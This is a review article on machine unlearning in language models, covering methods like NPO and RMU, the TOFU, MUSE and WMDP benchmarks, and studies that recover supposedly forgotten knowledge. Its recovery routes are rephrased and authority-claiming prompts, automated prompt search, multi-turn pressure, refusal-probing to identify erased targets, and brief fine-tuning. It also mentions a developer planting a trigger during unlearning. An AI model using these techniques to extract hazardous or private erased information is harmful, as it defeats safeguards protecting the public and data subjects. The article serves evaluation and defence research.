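# How unlearning in language models can be undone or switched by an adversary

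## What unlearning changes in a model, and how recovery is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and what the model learns from its training text is spread across them. A developer therefore cannot delete a document from a model like a row from a database. Most unlearning methods instead train the finished model further to counter the unwanted material. This may remove the information, or it may leave it in the weights but keep it out of ordinary answers. If the information is still there, an adversary with the right access can recover it, or a dishonest developer can arrange for it to return when the model is given a chosen signal.

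Researchers call the examples whose influence should go the forget set, and the examples on which behaviour should stay the same the retain set. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after it. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which somebody trains from scratch without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the task by that standard: the unlearned model should behave like a model that only ever saw the retain set. (Formal definitions go further and put a numerical bound on the difference between the two.)

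### Why developers unlearn, and why they seldom retrain

Privacy is the oldest reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that their personal data be erased, for example when they withdraw consent. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites this right as one of the main legal motives for unlearning. Language models can reproduce memorised details such as social security numbers, so deleting the source file is not enough to remove them from the model. Copyright holders also object to how models use their work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and models can also repeat passages from novels.

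Interest in unlearning hazardous knowledge came later. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would withstand jailbreaks better, because a jailbroken model cannot help with a weapon if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy requests the most viable use of unlearning because they name particular records. A dangerous capability isn't confined to particular records, and a model may rebuild it from the harmless chemistry or biology knowledge it keeps. They also note that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while engineers can only show a degree of removal.

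Retraining the model without the data would satisfy everyone, but *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation suite for unlearning, calls it too costly to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. In its example, two people ask for deletion 31 days apart, so a developer with a 30-day deadline has to finish the first deletion before the second request arrives. Retraining is a much larger job than unlearning because web training corpora contain trillions of tokens, according to the benchmark *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), whereas the news articles that *MUSE* sets out to unlearn contain 0.8 million. *MUSE* reports 4 to 9 seconds per training step on eight graphics processors, with about 65,000 tokens in each step. At that rate, ten passes over the news articles take less than twenty minutes.

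### The general objective

Most methods that change the weights minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$, computed on the forget set, falls as the model's behaviour on that set moves away from its original behaviour. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$, computed on the retain set, is low when the model still performs well there. The developer chooses the positive number $\lambda$, which sets how much the retain loss counts. Training makes many small changes to $\theta$, each lowering the sum a little.

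Ren and colleagues describe two usual choices for $\mathcal{L}_r$. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The other measures how far the next-token predictions of the model in training are from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model loses abilities it was meant to keep, and if $\lambda$ is too large, much of the forget set remains in the model.

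The formula uses the forget loss as a proxy for the retrained model, which defines success but is not available to the developer. A model can reach a low forget loss in many ways, and only some of them make it resemble a model that never saw the data.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training examples. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

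$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the forget set $D_f$. Each step lowers the probability of the forget-set answers and shifts it to other tokens, without specifying which ones. The hope is that this reverses the original training.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, the update from an example stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep moving away from their original values. They call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests on invented biographies, performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish.

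Their remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the one to forget:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

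The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two probabilities. It starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds, but the loss can never go below zero. The NPO gradient for an example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, so the two gradients are equal, and it shrinks as $r$ falls. If $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and each token of a 50-token answer has become 2.5 times less likely than before, then $r$ is about $10^{-20}$ and the factor is about 0.02, so that answer has little further effect on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

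NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that it has a weaker effect on the targeted data. NPO also gives the model no replacement answer to learn, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes. It slows its updates as the model moves away from the original, whether or not the result resembles a retrained model. Both methods' losses are computed from output probabilities and have no term for where the network stores the information, so training may lower those probabilities by changing weights elsewhere.

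Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced for hazardous knowledge, works inside the network. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a list of numbers for every token, its activations. RMU picks an early layer and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout. The forget loss pulls the activations on forget-set text toward a multiple of that direction:

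$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the chosen layer's activation for token $t$ in the model being trained, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets how large the activations should become. The retain loss has the same form but replaces $c\,\mathbf{u}$ with the original model's activations on retain-set text, which keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

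Li and colleagues change the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers are unchanged, but on hazardous text they receive large activations that they cannot process. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that their size produced the effect and that a random direction worked as well. The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages about offensive computer security from GitHub, and the retain set consisted of general encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues concede that a method confined to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and later work likened hazardous text in an RMU model to a trigger, an input pattern that switches on a trained-in behaviour.

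### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on recovery rests on three test sets from 2024. The early scores on them come from models such as Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B and are no longer a guide to what current models can do, but the test sets are still in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) also used it.

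For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They train a model on the whole set, then use an unlearning method to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the experimenters know the model learned about them only from this data. They can also make the comparison model with little compute, by fine-tuning (further training on a small data set) the same base model on only the remaining authors. That model isn't trained from scratch, but it works as a comparison because it has never seen data about the forgotten authors.

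Forget Quality, the main TOFU score, is the p-value of a statistical test between the unlearned model and the comparison model. For each question in the forget set, testers divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, after adjusting for length. The test checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, though one may still exist. Differences are harder to detect with the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. In 2024, none of four baseline methods, including gradient ascent, scored above 0.01 on that set with Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues report scores above 0.91 for several newer methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

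MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one part and the Harry Potter books in the other. Lee and colleagues judge an unlearned model on six criteria. Three matter to the owner of the data: whether the model can continue the original text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. The other three matter to the developer, who needs the model to stay useful and the unlearning to work on large forget sets and over repeated removal requests. The comparison model is again a base model fine-tuned on the retain set only. For the news part, Lee and colleagues started from a base model released before the articles were published.

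Their news results, on a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the true text or answer, show why a comparison model is worth having:

| Model | Word-for-word text, forget set | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent, no retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
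| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

A model retrained without the articles still scores 20.8 and 33.1, because common phrasing and sensible guesses partly match the real text and answers. Unlearning should therefore aim for those scores rather than zero, and the two methods that reach zero destroy the model. The model unlearned using NPO with the ordinary retain loss has almost stopped reproducing the articles, but it answers questions about them far better than the retrained model does, so a check only for copied text would wrongly pass it.

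WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about precursors and components of dangerous topics, and about topics close to them, and removed anything they considered sensitive. To check that the questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

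RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on computer security, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The loss was larger in nearby subjects, with accuracy on ordinary virology questions dropping from 52.4% to 25.9%. WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so the 25% guessing rate serves as the baseline. This baseline is rough because a model trained without any hazardous text might still score above 25% from general biology knowledge alone.

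### Suppression, removal and the attacker's access

Information is removed if nobody can get it from the weights any more easily than from a retrained model, and suppressed if it is still in the weights but does not show in ordinary answers. Testing ordinary answers cannot distinguish removal from suppression. For example, Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's top answer to a question becomes wrong but the probability it assigns to the right answer does not change.

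Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their inventors aimed at removal or suppression. They put gradient ascent and NPO under removal, and RMU under suppression. But the aim is a poor guide to the result, and they cite a growing body of work in which removal methods behave like suppression. Public claims have also sometimes gone further than the evidence. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark*, its announcement of the first release, that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's caveat about obfuscation.

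Suppression may be enough for some purposes. A company that wants its customer-service model to stay off a topic may not care what is in the weights, whereas someone with a legal right to erasure probably does. Whether suppression is enough also depends largely on what an attacker can do with the model, and studies of recovery assume one of four levels of access.

An attacker who can only query a hosted model sends prompts and receives text and sometimes token probabilities. An attacker with fine-tuning access, which some providers offer, can also submit examples for further training, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues point out that the provider can therefore apply unlearning again after the customer's training and before anyone uses the model.

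Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it for as long as they like, read its activations and remove parts of it, and the developer cannot repair the copies. Li and colleagues state that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning, the recovery of forgotten knowledge by further training, in open-weight models.

An attacker may also control the unlearning process itself, by running it or supplying some of its data. Unlike the other attackers, this one acts before the model is in use and can plant a trigger then. Afterwards, the attacker may only need to ask the model ordinary questions.

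An attack that needs only prompts also works for someone who holds the weights, but a model that resists every prompt may still recover the unlearned knowledge after an hour of training. For example, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on a model unlearned with RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. A standard automated jailbreak also failed after 2,500 steps, though they tried it on just two prompts. But when they fine-tuned an RMU model on the computer-security forget set, its score on the computer-security questions recovered.

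### The retrained-model control

That last result is ambiguous because the forget set contains material relevant to the test, so even a model that had never seen this material would improve after training on it. Some of the regained score may come from recovered knowledge and some from new learning, and the final score alone is not enough to separate the two.

Recovery, in the strict sense, is getting forgotten information out of an unlearned model that a retrained model would not give under the same treatment. Measuring it therefore requires testing a retrained model in the same way. In further training, both models get the same text, the same number of steps and the same test afterwards. In questioning, both get the same prompts, since a leading question or a half-finished sentence can let a model produce the answer without having learned it. Probes also need this comparison, because a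 probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up the subject from them.

Suppose the original model answers 65% of the questions about a forgotten subject correctly and the unlearned model answers 30%. An attacker then trains the unlearned model further, raising its score to 58%. Unlearning removed 35 points and the attack restored 28, an apparent recovery of 80%. Now suppose that a retrained model also starts at 30% and that the same further training raises it to 45%. Then 15 of the 28 points reflect new learning from the further training, and only the remaining 13 count as recovery, which is 37% of what unlearning removed.

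A 13-point gap between the two models would still mean that removal had failed, if the test is large enough to measure it. On a test with as many questions as the biology part of WMDP, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points if the two results are treated as independent. On the smallest TOFU set, which has 40 questions, it is about 11 points, so a 13-point gap could easily be due to chance.

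Comparing models' final scores is safer than comparing their gains, because the models may start at different scores. In the example both begin at 30%, so both comparisons give the same answer. But real methods often overshoot and push scores too low, as the zeros in the MUSE table show. A model that then goes from 0 to 33 on the news questions has gained 33 points but has only reached the level of a model that never read the articles.

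Lee and colleagues and Maini and colleagues built comparison models for their benchmarks and used them to judge unlearned models, but did not train both kinds of model further. Doing so takes little compute for TOFU and MUSE. It is much harder for knowledge that a model picked up in its original training, as in WMDP, because building the comparison model requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. An easier substitute is to test on held-out facts, which are forgotten facts that the tester leaves out of the further training and that nobody could infer from the facts included. If the model recalls them afterward, the further training cannot have taught them.

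## Tests that only ask questions

A user of a hosted model can change only the question, so the simplest attack on unlearning is to rephrase it. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors in TOFU and then made it forget two of them. They did this separately with NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO, called SimNPO and AltPO. SimNPO drops the reference model from the NPO loss, and AltPO also rewards the model for a plausible alternative answer.

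A second language model then rewrote each of the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles. Some styles involved giving the unlearned model a role to play or claiming special authority, while others involved posing the question as a hypothetical or beginning an answer for the model to complete. The attacking model revised and retried prompts that failed. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the true answer and gave it a leakage score between 0 and 1. Four methods, eight styles and 40 questions make 1,280 responses, and the attack success rate is the share that scored above 0.2.

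The average success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. At face value, unlearning lowered the success rate by at most 14.7 percentage points. Claims of authority and fake system instructions worked best, at 82.5% to 90%, and multiple-choice wording worked worst, at 45% to 70%.

On the same 40 questions, every method except RMU (0.765) had a Forget Quality score above 0.91, but differences can go undetected with so few questions. Two other methods, which only add material to the prompt and don't change the weights, scored 0.27 and 0.41 on the 40 questions, which also counts as no detectable difference from the comparison model. With 400 questions, their scores fell to 0.001 and 0.006. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO kept scores above 0.94 on the larger set, but Gupta and colleagues did not attack any model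 on that set because it would have taken too much computation.

### What the judge counts as a leak

A small audit in the same paper shows how the success rate can mislead. A member of the team read ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model was asked for the occupations of an author's parents, who were a florist and a game developer. It answered that they were an architect and a journalist, yet the judge gave the answer a leakage score of 0.739, probably because eleven of the fourteen words in the true answer recur in the false one, in the same order. Gupta and colleagues support their use of the judge by citing a correlation of 0.924 between its scores and a measure of word overlap, but a judge that rewards overlap will also give high scores to wrong answers that are worded like the true ones.

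A stricter threshold would not fix this, because three responses in the audit that reproduce the true answer almost word for word scored 0.646, 0.629 and 0.412, all lower than the false answer about the parents. Another correct response scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. The team chose the ten examples to cover all methods and styles, so the audit cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the other 1,270.

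Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example of recovery, a SimNPO model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which someone who had never heard of him might guess from his name. The audit counts the answer that he is male as another success. Nobody would guess that he won the Prix Goncourt, though, and the AltPO model reproduced the full sentence stating this. The attacks clearly reached some stored information, but the success rate doesn't separate it from guesses and errors by the judge.

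Gupta and colleagues did not attack a retrained model with the same prompts, although Forget Quality already requires a comparison model. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is recovery. The result would be severe if the retrained model scored 20% under the same attacks, but if it scored 70%, little of the reported score would be recovery.

The 87.5% has a similar problem, because Gupta and colleagues do not specify which model they attacked. They attribute the score to the "unprotected base model", but elsewhere they use "base" for Llama before any training on TOFU. "Unprotected" suggests the model trained on all 200 authors, in which case 87.5% is roughly the highest score available. If they attacked plain Llama, a model with no knowledge of these authors would have outscored every unlearned model, and the test would have measured no recovery.

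Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't explain all the leaks. If a few easy questions produced most of them, the same questions should score high under every unlearning method, but the correlations between methods were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29. A noisy judge would also lower these correlations, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the team's summary for Microsoft Research, attributes the gap to changed questions and strategic prompts. But a direct request for the full factual answer, the style closest to the ordinary question, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Much of the gap may therefore come from using two different ways of scoring a model, and less of it from the difference between ordinary and clever questions.

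Translation gave the opposite result. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a leak when a response's word overlap with the true answer exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) did. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. One would expect this pattern if the team compared the responses with English reference answers, since a correct reply in Arabic shares almost no words with an English sentence, while one in German keeps names and titles recognisable. They do not state the language of the references or give a score for the original model, and they warn against comparing the 2.95% directly with the attack success rates.

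### Searching for a prompt that works

Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from the automated search introduced in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). The search uses an attacking model that needs no access to the weights. This model first writes 1,500 versions of a question, and a judge scores the responses. The search keeps the 20 best prompts and writes 80 variations of each, then repeats with smaller numbers. The attacking model changes low-scoring prompts heavily and adjusts only the wording of high-scoring ones. After five rounds, the search has tried up to 4,220 prompts on a single question, and the attack succeeds if any one of them works.

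On 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors, with a Llama model of one billion weights, the ordinary question almost never worked. The search raised the success rate from 4.75% to 36.25% for NPO, from 2% to 60% for SimNPO, from 1.5% to 30% for AltPO and from 0.25% to 16.5% for RMU. Repeated sampling with 1,000 attempts and no refinement of the prompt made SimNPO leak on 45.25% of the questions, but RMU on only 1.75%.

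Gupta and colleagues tested the same four methods, but the results for near-ordinary questions were about 80% in their study and under 5% in this one. Their lenient judge is the most likely cause of the gap. They also used a larger model, had it unlearn fewer authors and retried failed prompts, any of which could contribute. RMU leaked most in one study and least of the four in the other.

Rybak and colleagues argue that no prompt should reliably recover something a model has truly forgotten. This holds when the attacker does not know the answer, but their attacking model is given the answer and can work hints into the prompt. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya had this problem with a similar automated attack in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026). They caught prompts that contained the answer outright but kept missing indirect clues, so they left the attack out of their evaluation.

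More attempts also make a false success more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts one response in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success over 4,220 attempts is about 34%. Running the same search against a retrained model would measure the combined effect of hints and judging errors, but Rybak and colleagues' main results cover only unlearned models.

The WMDP results call for even more caution. On 100 biology questions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary questioning gave between 21% and 32% correct answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The search raised this to 60% for NPO and to 93% for a method that trains the model to reply that it does not know. But the attacking model also received the probabilities of all four options and could adjust its prompt until the correct one had the highest probability. A model with no relevant knowledge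 might be just as easy to push toward a chosen letter. Searching for prompts that favor a wrong option would test this.

### Asking the model to think again

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used the WMDP biology questions and needed no elaborate prompts. They let an unlearned model answer, then either asked it to reconsider or told it that a wrong answer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

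| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | After being told of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 69.7 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 31.9 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The last column needs its own guessing rate because telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one option. Someone who guesses gets a quarter of the questions right at first, then a third of the rest, for half in total. NPO's 69.7% is far above that. Pan and Wang also prevented the models from repeating the rejected option. NPO then chose the right one of the remaining three in 60% of cases, against 33% for guessing.

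The request to reconsider is stronger evidence because it gives the model no information. A model without the knowledge should stay near 25%, but the model unlearned using NPO with a retain loss reached 52.8%, more than halfway back to the original model's score. The attack used neither a judge nor knowledge of the answers. The effect was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where the score rose from 25.5% to 36.6% with the same method and did not change with plain NPO.

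Unrelated conversation had a similar effect. Pan and Wang had the models answer a series of questions, with feedback after each, before the test question. Some series used other WMDP questions, which might teach the model something. Others used sociology questions, and accuracy on the biology questions still rose for Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. On Zephyr, this worked only when the earlier questions were multiple-choice. Since the sociology questions contain no virology, the gain must come from knowledge the model already had.

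RMU's results barely changed, but this may be more because the model rarely changed its answers than because it had forgotten. When Pan and Wang told the Llama model that it was wrong, it changed its answer in only 18% of cases after unlearning with RMU, compared with 99% with NPO. Strengthening the other methods by raising the learning rate also lowered accuracy in the second round, and the models eventually stopped changing their answers at all.

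### Where the studies clash

Diamant and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about users who can only ask questions. They tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B and recorded the highest accuracy that any of several attacks achieved. Most of these highest scores came from an attack that uses the model's weights. Two other attacks need only prompts. One inserts an invented dialogue history, and the other approaches the subject gradually over several turns. Neither raised any unlearned Llama model's accuracy on the biology questions above 26%.

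The exception was a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM (erasure of language memory), which trains a model to imitate the predictions it would make as a novice. Its accuracy rose from 26.6% to 54.1% under the gradual attack. Placing solved school and college biology questions before the test question raised accuracy slightly more, to 55.8%.

The results for NPO and RMU, all on Llama models, show how much depends on the test:

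| Study and test | NPO, ordinary question | NPO, attack | RMU, ordinary question | RMU, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, TOFU, average of eight styles | – | 72.8 | – | 84.3 |
| Rybak and colleagues, TOFU, best of up to 4,220 prompts | 4.8 | 36.3 | 0.3 | 16.5 |
| Rybak and colleagues, WMDP biology, same search | 25.0 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Pan and Wang, WMDP biology, request to reconsider | 24.9 | 47.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
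| Diamant and colleagues, WMDP biology, stronger of two prompt-only attacks | 29.5 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

The last two rows conflict most directly, since both studies applied NPO to eight-billion-parameter Llama models and used the same questions. Different training settings may explain part of the conflict, and the way an unlearned model fails may explain another part. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, the SimNPO model scored 24.67% under both prompt-only attacks and with each of three sets of solved examples placed before the question. Five identical scores suggest that the model gives the same letter every time. An attack that doesn't change that letter recovers no knowledge, while asking the model to reconsider can lead it to a second choice that draws more on what it still knows.

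RMU resists best in both WMDP studies that include it, but it also does considerable damage to harmless knowledge. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 harmless biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. The original Llama model answered all of them correctly, and the RMU version answered 26%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 60% to 40%. Their Zephyr RMU model kept almost all of its general knowledge, but its score on the nearby questions still fell from 98% to 47%. RMU's resistance to questions may simply reflect this damage, since a model that has become useless across a whole subject gives attackers little.

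All of these studies used small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The studies simulate the access that a user of a hosted service has, but they do not test the much larger models that companies host today. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to those larger models.

### Learning what a model was made to forget

Even if an unlearned model keeps the answer hidden, an unusual refusal may reveal which question someone wanted suppressed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* gives the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a patient's HIV treatment. If the assistant answers ordinary questions about that patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link between the two.

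The attack in that paper, targeted active search, needs only the model's text replies and a supply of questions that the model should still answer. It extracts names from those questions and turns the rest into templates with a gap for a name. On TOFU this gives 223 names and 3,606 templates, or 804,138 possible questions, far too many to ask. After grouping templates with the same meaning, the search keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for every name. Both start at 1. Each normal answer raises $\beta$, and each refusal raises $\alpha$ by a larger amount because refusals are rare. The estimate that a name belongs to the forget set is

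$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and the search also tracks how uncertain each estimate still is. It concentrates on names that look suspicious or that it has hardly tried, and applies the same procedure to the templates. At the end it puts the most suspicious name into every template and collects the questions that the model refuses.

The paper tests three unlearning methods on three models from the Llama and Gemma families, using TOFU and two other sets of invented data. When the model had forgotten material about one target, the search identified that target in every run. It needed 5,000 questions on TOFU, or about 2,500 with a rule for stopping early. It then reconstructed 87% of the forgotten TOFU questions, though only 58% of the questions it proposed were in the forget set. With two forgotten targets, it always ranked both above every other candidate but sometimes got the number of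 targets wrong.

Good scores on ordinary tests of forgetting gave no protection. On PISTOL, a data set about relations between pairs of entities, NPO models gave answers that shared no words with the forgotten ones, yet the search still reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. Stronger refusal can make the target easier to spot, and refusing a wider range of questions damages knowledge that the model should keep.

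The attack applies to fewer cases than its perfect identification rate suggests. It assumes that the forgotten person or company still appears in the retained data, as when a model keeps someone's public record and loses a private detail. If the developer removed every mention, the search would have no name to try. The attack also relies on visible refusals, so it might miss an unlearning method that makes the model give plausible wrong answers. For a privacy request, though, it is realistic that a public record would remain, and the request may then draw attention to the fact the person wanted erased.

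### When every question fails

A single specific, unguessable answer shows that information can still be retrieved, as with the Prix Goncourt. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is gone. If none of 40 questions produces a leak, the leak rate for similar questions could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence, and the result doesn't cover untried kinds of prompt.

Diamant and colleagues' results for OrthoGrad show how much knowledge prompt-only attacks can miss. OrthoGrad limits each forgetting update to directions that disturb the retain set as little as possible. Their Llama model scored 69.1% on the biology questions before unlearning and 27.4% afterwards. Both prompt-only attacks left accuracy at 24.7%, so a tester who ran only those would have had good reason to conclude that the knowledge was gone. The third attack used the model's weights to compute which text to place before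 the question, and accuracy rose to 62.5%. A user of the hosted model could have typed the same text without access to the weights, if they had known it.

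## Tests that train the model further

An attacker who can train an unlearned model further can change its weights, so the attacker does not need to find a question that draws out the unlearned knowledge. But if the model's score rises during this training, the model may have learned the material again instead of recovering it. The available studies differ mainly in how well they rule this out.

### Training on the forget set

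Li and colleagues' RMU model regained its computer-security score after training on the forget set. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for the same effect in eight unlearning methods, which they applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). The forget set was 1,600 passages of hazardous biology, and the retain set was up to 1,600 encyclopedia passages. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published model, for 65 in all. They tried eleven attacks on each, five that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or activations.

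Three of those six are kinds of fine-tuning, which the team ran with nine settings. Four runs used hazardous text from the forget set, four used harmless biology papers and one used ordinary encyclopedia text. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less compute because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones.

The paper's headline claim is that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo unlearning, and according to its text, every run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The list of settings contradicts this for four of the nine runs, which used 400 passages and 25 or 50 steps. The other five used 64 passages and between 1 and 16 steps.

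The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology for the best version of each method. The last column is a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation, which shows whether the model was still usable.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
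| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU trained against attacks on its activations | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise (pushes activations on harmful text toward noise) | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (sends those activations in an unrelated direction) | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR (trains against a simulated fine-tuning attacker) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J (projects out activations that matter for the forget set) | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

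Six methods left the model usable, and further training restored more than 30 percentage points in all six models. The ELM model ended one point above the original. TAR resisted further training best, but its model could barely write fluent text, so Che and colleagues give it little credit for that resistance.

The paper does not report applying the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, so the four runs on forget-set passages may have taught the unlearned model some of the answers.

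The shortest run is more informative. It updated the weights once, using 64 passages of harmless biology totaling at most about 33,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which would mean about 300 more correct answers on the full set of biology questions. One update on so little text could hardly have taught that many facts, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. Some of it may be harmless knowledge, though. Unlearning can damage a model's general knowledge of biology, and repairing that damage would raise the score even if the hazardous material were gone.

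Fast recovery is easy to find, and Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples. But speed alone is hard to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, no particular number of steps separates uncovering hidden knowledge from learning it from scratch, which leaves no reliable baseline. A method that only slowed fine-tuning would also appear to have removed the knowledge if the test measured speed.

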